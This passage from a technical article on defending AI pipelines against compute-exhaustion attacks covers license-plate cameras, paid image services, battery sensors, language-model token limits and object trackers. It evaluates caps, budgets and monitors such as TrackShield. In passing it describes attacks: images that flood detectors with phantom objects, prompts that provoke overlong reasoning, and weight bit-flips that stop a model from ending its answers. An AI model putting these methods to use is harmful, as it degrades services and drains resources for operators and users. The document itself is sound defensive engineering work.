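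The *National ANPR Standards for Policing and Law Enforcement* (2026) set the limits for automatic number plate recognition by police cameras in the United Kingdom. A fixed camera must capture 98% of the plates that are visible to a person from its position and meet the reflectiveness standard, and it must read 95% of the captured plates correctly. It must do this "at all times", and the national system must not lose any data. The time from reading a plate to raising an alarm should be at most four seconds for 95% of reads.

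Such a camera can therefore miss at most one plate in 50, while one alarm in 20 may be late. A queue that discards 3% of genuine cars fails this standard, however well it maintains the frame rate. By the estimate above, a queue might stay within the limit at an attack share of 1% but would probably exceed it at 10%. A filter that refuses whole frames has to meet the same limit, and the test of AESOP's classifier on 100 clean images is too small to show that it does.

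Extra work is easier to accept if the camera has mains power and enough spare capacity to keep its alarms on time. The operator could also save frames whose detections overflowed the queue and process them when the attack ends. Investigators would then have a complete record, although the alarms would come too late to stop a passing car. The standards already require local systems to be able to keep plate reads and their images for seven days in case the connection to the national system fails. Saving unprocessed frames would similarly prevent data loss when the camera's own pipeline fails.

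A city that uses cameras only to estimate traffic could tolerate losing many more detections if the losses were random. It would still need to know when the queue was discarding detections, or it might mistake an attack for light traffic.

### Which costs a paid interface can bear

A company that analyzes customers' images through a paid interface is easier to attack than a roadside camera, because the attacker can upload altered files directly. To attack the camera, the attacker would have to change its video feed or place something in its view, and Li and colleagues tested neither. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, notes that access to a public interface may be enough for a compute-exhaustion attack, and that repeated attacks can raise operating costs as well as degrade the service.

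The provider's main problem is work that nobody pays for. If it charges a fixed price per image, it earns the same from an attacked image, which triggers about 930 plate calls, as from an ordinary one, which triggers less than one on average. With batching and a higher threshold, customers would not notice an attack on 1% of images. But if the provider paid another company for each plate call, its plate-recognition bill would be 12.6 times as high as without the attack.

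A refusal is comparatively harmless for such a service if the customer receives a clear error and isn't charged. *Securing AI Systems* suggests stopping any request that exceeds a time or energy limit and returning an error. A wrongly refused customer can try again later or contact support, although one whose images repeatedly resemble attacks will probably leave. The provider can therefore accept a false-positive rate that would be too high for a police camera, particularly during an attack.

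Silent data loss is worse for a paid service. A customer who uploads a photograph of a parking lot and receives 20 license plates has no reason to suspect that the queue discarded 30 more. The provider has charged full price for an incomplete answer, and the customer may act on it. If the result included a count of discarded detections, the customer could decide whether to pay for another attempt.

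The provider could also charge by computation. That would discourage attackers who use their own money, but not those with stolen accounts. It could also hurt honest customers who forward images from the public. For example, a parking company whose visitors upload photos of their cars would pay for 930 plate calls whenever a visitor sent an attacked image.

### Which costs a battery-powered sensor can bear

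A battery-powered sensor has the opposite priorities from a police camera. *Automated License Plate Recognition for Resource-Constrained Environments* (Padmasiri, Shashirangana and colleagues, 2022) describes a plate reader meant to catch poachers' vehicles in remote areas without a power grid or internet connection. On a 10,400 mAh battery, about the size of a large phone charger, the most powerful version processed images continuously for about 13 hours. To make the battery last longer, the device goes into standby when it has detected no vehicle for a while, and a motion trigger wakes it.

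Standby can save a lot of energy. *Sustainable Hierarchical Networking for Extreme-Edge AI-Based Wildlife Monitoring in Resource-Constrained Environments* estimates that a wildlife camera uses about 64 watt-hours a day if a motion sensor wakes it and 801 if it runs continuously. The second figure was calculated, not measured. By these numbers, an attack that kept the camera awake all day would multiply its energy use by about 12.5 and drain a battery meant to last a week in just over half a day.

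That ratio is also the upper limit on the increase in daily energy use, because a device cannot draw more than its full power. An attack that multiplies the operations by 2,407 therefore does not raise daily energy use by the same factor. Once the processor is busy all the time, further work only adds to the backlog. Li and colleagues report that their attack raised the energy per image on the wildlife pipeline from 0.04 to 1,720 joules, a factor of 43,000, but they give no table of energy measurements. Combined with their latency figures, these numbers imply that the hardware drew 2 watts on clean images and 195 watts under attack. On a small device with a fixed maximum power, the increase would be much smaller.

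Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025), in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, found that compute-exhaustion attacks on models for wearable sensors also drained batteries faster and delayed results. The same study examined pruning, which removes parts of a network that contribute little to its answers. In one result listed in the survey by Gu and colleagues, pruning reduced the extra energy use caused by tampering with a model's training from about 4 times the normal level to about 1.3 times, with some loss of accuracy.

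Missed detections are usually acceptable for a wildlife camera. If it discards half its sightings for an hour, researchers lose a few records, but if its battery runs out, they lose every sighting until someone replaces it. A filter that wrongly refuses a few percent of images therefore does little harm, unless it keeps refusing the same rare species. Missed detections matter more for a poacher detector, because a single missed vehicle may be a poacher's.

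Bounded queues suit a battery-powered sensor less well than this tolerance for loss suggests, because they act after the detector has used energy. In AESOP's all-attack tests, the pipeline with bounded queues still performed at least twice the normal number of operations. A small classifier in front of the detector would save more energy on each image it caught, but the device would have to run it on every image. The motion trigger uses much less energy than the classifier. It also makes the attack harder, because an altered image has no effect on a device in standby until something moves.

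## Capping the work a request can trigger

A cap sets a maximum on the work that one admitted input can cause, which none of the four defenses does. The system counts boxes, tokens, image crops or seconds as it works, and when the count reaches a fixed number, it stops or discards the excess.

In the running example, an ordinary request takes 10 milliseconds and an attack input takes 10 seconds. If the service stops every request after 100 milliseconds, the amplification cannot exceed 10. With attacks at 1% of requests, the load falls from 5.5 to about 0.55, just above the normal 0.5. The cap does not limit the share of requests that are attacks, so an attacker can still overload the service by sending more than about 11% of the requests. At 50%, the load would be 2.75.

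### Why a cap does not have to recognize attacks

An attacker can disguise an input to get past a filter, as the *ReasoningBomb* prompts did, but the disguise doesn't help against a cap, which depends only on how much work the request triggers.

A token limit also works regardless of how the attacker caused the extra work. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes an attack that flips bits in a language model's stored weights so that the model stops producing the marker that ends an answer. A prompt filter wouldn't catch this attack because nothing is wrong with the requests, but the answers still stop at the token limit as long as the serving software enforces it from outside the model.

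A cap also harms legitimate requests that need more work than it allows. The harm is small where the counted quantity has a natural limit, such as the number of cars that can fit in a frame of a road. It is greater for reasoning, because nobody knows in advance how long a hard question will take.

### Admission caps and emission caps

An admission cap limits the items entering an expensive stage, so it bounds that stage's work. An emission cap limits the results leaving a stage, which bounds the work of later stages but usually not that of the stage itself.

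Ultralytics, the company behind several versions of the YOLO detector, caps both the number of boxes that enter non-maximum suppression (NMS) and the number it returns. Its software drops low-confidence boxes, sorts the rest, passes at most the top 30,000 to NMS, and returns at most 300 of those that survive. The first cap is too high to affect YOLOv5 or YOLOv8, which can propose only about 25,000 and 8,000 boxes respectively, according to Gu and colleagues. The real maximum is therefore the number of boxes each version can propose. On an ordinary processor, attacks on YOLOv5 could make NMS take two seconds, while attacks on YOLOv8 kept it under half a second.

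Monteuuis and colleagues, who re-evaluated four NMS attacks, lowered the emission cap from 300 to 10. The number of boxes on attacked images fell from 152–300 to 6–8, compared with five on clean images under the same cap. The lower cap shortens the list passed to whatever runs after NMS, but it may not reduce the work of NMS itself. The software applies the cap after NMS has finished, so the count could not exceed 10 even if NMS compared just as many boxes as before.

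A cap on a stage's output can reduce that stage's own work if the stage stops once it reaches the cap. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) takes the most confident box, removes those that overlap it, and repeats. With 20,000 boxes that don't overlap, it makes about 200 million comparisons. If it stopped after keeping 300, it would make at most 6 million. The routine that Ultralytics uses finds all the boxes to keep before it shortens the list, so the cap doesn't reduce the number of comparisons.

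Lowering the admission cap would be more direct. Admitting 1,000 boxes instead of 20,000 would cut the number of NMS comparisons by a factor of about 400. Gu and colleagues found no study that measured NMS time under attack at different admission caps.

A time limit is another option, but it can affect other customers. When Ultralytics' NMS exceeds its time limit, it skips the remaining images in the batch. If a service batches images from several customers, one attacked image could prevent other customers from getting their results.

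### Limits on tokens

Each output token takes one decoding step, so a limit of 500 output tokens also limits decoding to 500 steps, whatever the prompt. But an output limit doesn't restrict prefill, the work of reading the prompt. A user could submit a 100,000-token document and ask for a one-word answer, so the operator also needs a separate limit on prompt length.

Choosing the output limit is harder. Qwen3-32B generates about 1,400 tokens on average for a factual question, so a limit of 4,000 would hold the amplification relative to those questions to about 2.9. But it would cut off the average response to a competition mathematics problem less than a third of the way through, after the server had generated 4,000 tokens without giving the customer an answer. A limit of 16,000 would leave room for the average competition problem, but the amplification could reach 11.

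Several methods encourage a model to write less. Gu and colleagues describe one that tells the model to reason concisely, which shortened answers by about 48%. Another, CoT-Valve, adjusts the model's weights and cut the average reasoning on school mathematics problems from 741 tokens to 225, with almost no loss of accuracy. When ordinary answers are shorter, a lower hard limit cuts off fewer of them. The operator still needs a hard limit, because an attacker can contradict an instruction in the prompt, and training that shortens average answers doesn't guarantee a maximum.

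### How a tracker accumulates work

A limit on each frame can fail when the system carries work over from one frame to the next, as an object tracker does. The tracker keeps a track for each object it is following and compares every track with every new detection to decide which belong together. The number of comparisons is the number of tracks times the number of detections. When an object disappears behind a truck, the tracker keeps its track for a while, often 30 frames, in case the object comes back.

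*TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which tracking two pedestrians takes 2 · 2 = 4 comparisons per frame. If the detector can report at most five boxes and the tracker keeps unmatched tracks for four frames, an attacker who fills all five boxes with phantoms can build up 20 tracks. Matching these tracks against the five boxes takes 20 · 5 = 100 comparisons, 25 times as many, even though the detector never exceeds its limit.

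SlowTrack, an attack on self-driving cars' cameras, increased the tracker's average pool from 20.5 to 1,678 tracks on a Jetson AGX Orin board, even though the detector could report no more than 500 boxes per frame. Tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds.

### TrackShield's caps inside the tracker

TrackShield caps how many tracks and detections can enter each of the tracker's matching stages. ByteTrack, the tracker in the main tests, first matches tracks with confident detections, then matches the leftover tracks with less confident detections, and finally deals with tracks too new to be certain. Gu and colleagues counted the tracks and detections at each stage in normal video and set the caps at the 99th percentile plus a 1% margin.

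The resulting caps were 24 tracks and 20 detections for the confident stage, 4 and 19 for the less confident stage, and 2 and 4 for new tracks. The tracker therefore makes at most

24 · 20 + 4 · 19 + 2 · 4 = 564

comparisons per frame, however many phantoms the detector reports. Without the caps, 1,678 tracks and 500 detections could require about 840,000.

The caps do not shrink the pool, so TrackShield adds a monitor for unusual growth in it. When growth looks suspicious, the monitor limits how many new tracks the tracker may start. If growth continues to look suspicious, the monitor also deletes tracks that meet at least two of three conditions: they are young, they have matched few detections, and their confidence is low. The table gives results for the same video with and without each part.

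| Configuration | Average pool | Tracking time | p99 of whole camera system | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defense | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 41.4 ms | 0% |
| No attack, full TrackShield | 20.5 | 4.35 ms | 42.4 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defense | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 190.9 ms | 100% |
| Attack, monitor without caps | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 94.6 ms | 100% |
| Attack, caps alone | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 58.4 ms | 79.6% |
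| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 48.8 ms | 0.7% |

The caps alone removed more than nine-tenths of the tracking time, but the system still missed a 50-millisecond deadline on 79.6% of frames. It normally needs about 40 milliseconds per frame, so it has little time for extra work. Some of that work came from tracks that the caps excluded from matching, because the tracker still had to predict their positions, sort them and store them. In the tested version of ByteTrack, many of these tracks never expired, and the pool grew steadily during the test. A longer attack would probably have pushed the tracking time with caps alone above 12.62 milliseconds.

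Deleting tracks brought the system back under its deadline, but in a separate accuracy test on the same video, the tracker missed 12,047 of 12,075 real object positions. Without a defense, the attacked tracker missed 8,263 and reported 189,508 phantoms, so its output was already close to useless. One reason for the extra misses is that the monitor deletes young tracks with few matches during a suspected attack, and every new track fits that description, even when the object is real. However, when Gu and colleagues exempted tracks on their first frame and loosened the rule on matches, the tracker still missed more than 95% of real positions. The caps admit the detections with the highest confidence scores, and the attack gives phantoms high scores, so phantoms may have taken most of the places.

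Gu and colleagues argue that a prompt but degraded output is better than a late one, because the rest of the car then has a chance to notice the problem and fall back on something else. That depends on the output carrying a warning, since an almost empty list of pedestrians otherwise looks like an empty road. TrackShield could base such a warning on its monitor, which intervened on about 95% of attacked frames and 5% of normal ones.

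With no attack, the defense lowered a standard tracking score, which combines missed objects, false detections and mistaken identities, from 57.6 to 56.5. At a more sensitive setting, the monitor intervened on nearly every normal frame and the score fell to 17.4. Even the 56.5 may be optimistic, because the caps were set using clean frames from the test video, and a car would meet busier streets than those in its calibration video. The attacker in these tests also didn't adapt to TrackShield. An attacker who did could not raise the number of comparisons above 564, but might fool the monitor or add work outside the caps.

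### Work that happens before the cap

Gu and colleagues also added the caps to BoT-SORT-ReID, a tracker that recognizes objects by appearance as well as position. Tracking took 109 milliseconds per frame normally and 26.65 seconds under attack. With the caps, it took 10.94 seconds under attack, still about 100 times the normal time.

The caps worked as designed, and matching took almost none of that time. But before the caps apply, this tracker runs a neural network on every detection to describe its appearance, and that step alone took about 10.85 seconds. A cap has to come before the first step whose work depends on the count it limits, and an operator may have to measure each step to find it.

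### A cap in front of the tracker

In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested a cap between the detector and the tracker, using newer detectors that don't need NMS. These detectors evaluate a fixed number of possible objects in every image, so an attack hardly changes their running time, but the phantom objects it creates still reach the tracker.

The cap keeps the K most confident detections in each frame. A variant divides the image into regions and keeps three from each, to stop an attacker from scattering phantom detections across the whole frame. The table shows the share of detections each cap kept in clean frames, and how much slower the detector and tracker together ran under attack.

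| Detector | Cap | Normal detections kept | Time under attack, relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | None | 100% | 1.08 |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06 |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01 |
| RT-DETR | 3 per region | 33% | 1.04 |
| YOLO26 | None | 100% | 1.17 |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10 |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03 |
| YOLO26 | 3 per region | 88% | 1.09 |

On RT-DETR, a cap of 10 restored almost all the speed but kept only 42% of normal detections. That is a poor trade, since the uncapped system was only 8% slower and missed no deadlines in a separate test at the same attack strength. The regional variant restored less speed than the cap of 10 and kept fewer normal detections.

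The trade was poor because the attack raised RT-DETR's detections from about 23 per frame to only 37, so any cap low enough to save much work also removes normal detections. A cap offers a much better trade when an attack raises the count a hundredfold. Gu and colleagues produced much stronger slowdowns, up to 13.5-fold, with larger changes to the image and a different tracker and detector, but they did not test the cap against those attacks.

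The 42% may also overstate the loss. On the same video, YOLO26 detected about 6 objects per frame and RT-DETR about 23, so some of RT-DETR's lower-confidence detections may have been mistakes. Gu and colleagues counted detections without checking which were real. They note that an attacker who knows the cap could try to give ten phantoms higher confidence scores than every real object, so that the tracker receives only phantoms.

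The cap also limits only what enters the pool in each frame. With 10 detections per frame and a memory of 30 frames, the pool could still grow to about 300 tracks.

### Budgets for each path

In a pipeline that routes objects to different models, the operator can set a separate cap for each route. Li and colleagues, whose attack sends phantom cars to the license-plate reader, propose three defenses of this kind. They didn't test these defenses, and they say current pipeline software doesn't provide them.

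One proposal gives each path a work budget based on its share of normal traffic. For the traffic camera, 100 clean frames led to 64 plate-reader calls. Suppose the operator allows at most 5 crops from any frame and adds a token bucket in front of the plate reader. The bucket holds 20 tokens and gains 1.28 per frame, twice the normal rate. Over 100 frames, the plate reader receives at most 20 + 128 = 148 crops.

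| Attacked frames in 100 | Plate calls, no cap | At most 5 crops a frame | With the path budget as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 68 | 68 |
| 10 | 9,325 | 108 | 108 |
| 100 | about 93,000 | 500 | 148 |

The figures without a cap for 1 and 10 frames are Li and colleagues' measurements, and the rest are calculations. At 0.19 seconds a call, 148 crops take 28 seconds, in a run that normally lasts about 150 seconds. The 93,000 crops would take almost five hours. Unlike the results for noise or a classifier, the limit of 148 holds at any attack share. The detector still has to process every frame. A limit of 5 would discard real cars during a traffic jam, so the operator would have to use rush-hour video to set the limit.

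The budget also doesn't separate real crops from phantom ones. If every frame is an attack, the budget allows about twice as many crops as there are real cars, but all the crops it allows may be phantoms. Li and colleagues point out that the system at least reports an exceeded budget instead of slowing down without explanation.

Their second proposal is to monitor how traffic divides between the paths and raise an alarm when the split changes. Evidence from many frames is harder to fake than a single frame's appearance. At an attack share of 1%, calls to the plate reader rise almost 16-fold, which any monitor would detect. An attacker could stay below the alarm's threshold, but if that is set at twice the normal rate, an undetected attack can at most double the plate reader's work. An alarm doesn't stop any work until something responds to it, so it complements a budget. TrackShield similarly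 monitors the growth of a tracker's pool.

The remaining proposal attaches a record of origin to each input and admits it to the most compute-intensive path only if its source is trusted enough. The system might allow an established camera 20 crops per frame and a new account 2. This resembles the priority that Bounded Escalation gives to authenticated clients and has the same weakness, since someone who holds a printed pattern in front of a trusted camera benefits from that camera's trusted status.

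### Crowded scenes and hard questions

A cap discards the most when there is the most legitimate work to do. Monteuuis and colleagues set their limit at 10 detections to match the largest number of objects in any one image from a standard photo collection. Gu and colleagues say the same limit would discard real objects in dense traffic, where missing a pedestrian matters most.

For an operator, the defense did more damage than the attack on TrackShield's most crowded video. The attack raised the number of tracks in the pool only from 41.5 to 50.2, but the defense cut it to 4. Gu and colleagues excluded this video from their averages because the attack had failed on it, and they mention possible over-suppression.

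A token limit can also cut off answers to hard questions, and it repeatedly affects the same customers. A customer who translates single sentences never notices a limit of 500 tokens, while one who asks for long proofs may never receive a complete one. The operator can offer a higher limit to customers who pay for it, or return the partial answer, clearly labeled as incomplete, and let the customer decide whether to continue. Continuing should count as a new request, or an attacker could use it to avoid the cap.

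Varying the compute limit with the difficulty of the question would cut off fewer answers before they finish. But the system then has to estimate the difficulty, and an attacker can try to make an attack prompt look difficult. A fixed maximum that applies regardless of the estimate limits how much compute a misjudged prompt can use.

### When every cap holds and the total is still too large

Caps on separate stages multiply. Suppose an AI agent may call up to 10 tools and write up to 4,000 tokens after each call. A normal task takes two calls with 300 tokens each, or 600 tokens in total. An attacker can stay within both limits and still make the agent write 40,000 tokens, about 67 times the normal amount.

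Gu and colleagues conclude in their survey that local limits do not cap the work of the whole system unless something tracks the total. One way to do this is to give each request a single budget from which every stage deducts its work. With a total of 3,000 tokens, the agent in the example could still make 10 short calls or a few long ones, and the amplification could not exceed 5. The stages would need to measure work in a common unit, such as seconds on a particular GPU. An early stage could also use up the whole budget before the request produces a result, so the operator might reserve part of it for the last stage.

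A budget per request still leaves the number of requests open, and that is where the other defenses come in.

### Combining caps with the four defenses

A cap makes the other defenses more effective because most of their guarantees depend on the largest amount of work that one request can cause. These are the figures for the running example:

| Defense | Without a cap | With a cap of 100 ms per request |
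|---|---|---|
| Limit of 10 requests a minute per client | One attacking client overloads the service | About 30 attacking clients needed |
| Queue with 64 places | Up to almost 11 minutes of work waiting | Up to 6.4 seconds |
| Filter, when half of all inputs are attacks | Needs at least 99.7% recall | Needs at least 70% |

An operator should therefore choose the cap first, even though it acts later on a request's path than most of the others. On the path itself, it makes sense to put the checks that need the least computation at the front:

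1. Check the size of the input and the client's rate limit, which needs no model.
2. Run a fast filter. A slower one, such as a language-model judge, can wait until the load is high, and it needs a token limit of its own.
3. Preprocess the inputs that remain.
4. Apply an admission cap before each step whose work depends on a count, such as NMS, a tracker's appearance model or the plate reader.
5. Put the bounded queue behind the cap, and record everything that either of them discards.

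The order of the last two matters. In Li and colleagues' tests, a single attacked frame sent about 930 crops to a queue with 100 places. If each frame can send only 5 crops, filling the queue takes at least 20 frames, so one attacked frame cannot push out cars from other frames.

Capping answer length also lets a language-model server run more requests at once. If the server reserves the maximum answer length for each request, lowering that maximum from 4,000 tokens to 1,000 lets it run four times as many requests under the same allowance.

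Preprocessing may add little to a tight cap on plate-reader calls. Noise reduced the calls from an attacked frame from about 930 to about 200, but 200 phantoms are still more than enough to fill a cap of 5. With that cap, preprocessing would save almost no work in the plate reader and might not keep the real cars in the frame from being dropped. A filter that rejects the frame before the detector runs also saves the detector's work, but it loses any real cars in the frame.

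No published test covers this whole sequence. None of the defenses in a September 2026 survey by Gu and colleagues had been shown to bound an attack end to end. They consider TrackShield the closest because its tests measured the whole camera system's delay and missed deadlines, but its guarantee covers only the matching stages. In *TrackFlood*, they suggest that a cap in front of the tracker would complement the caps inside it. Together, the caps would also limit the appearance model that took 10.85 seconds, but neither paper tests the combination.
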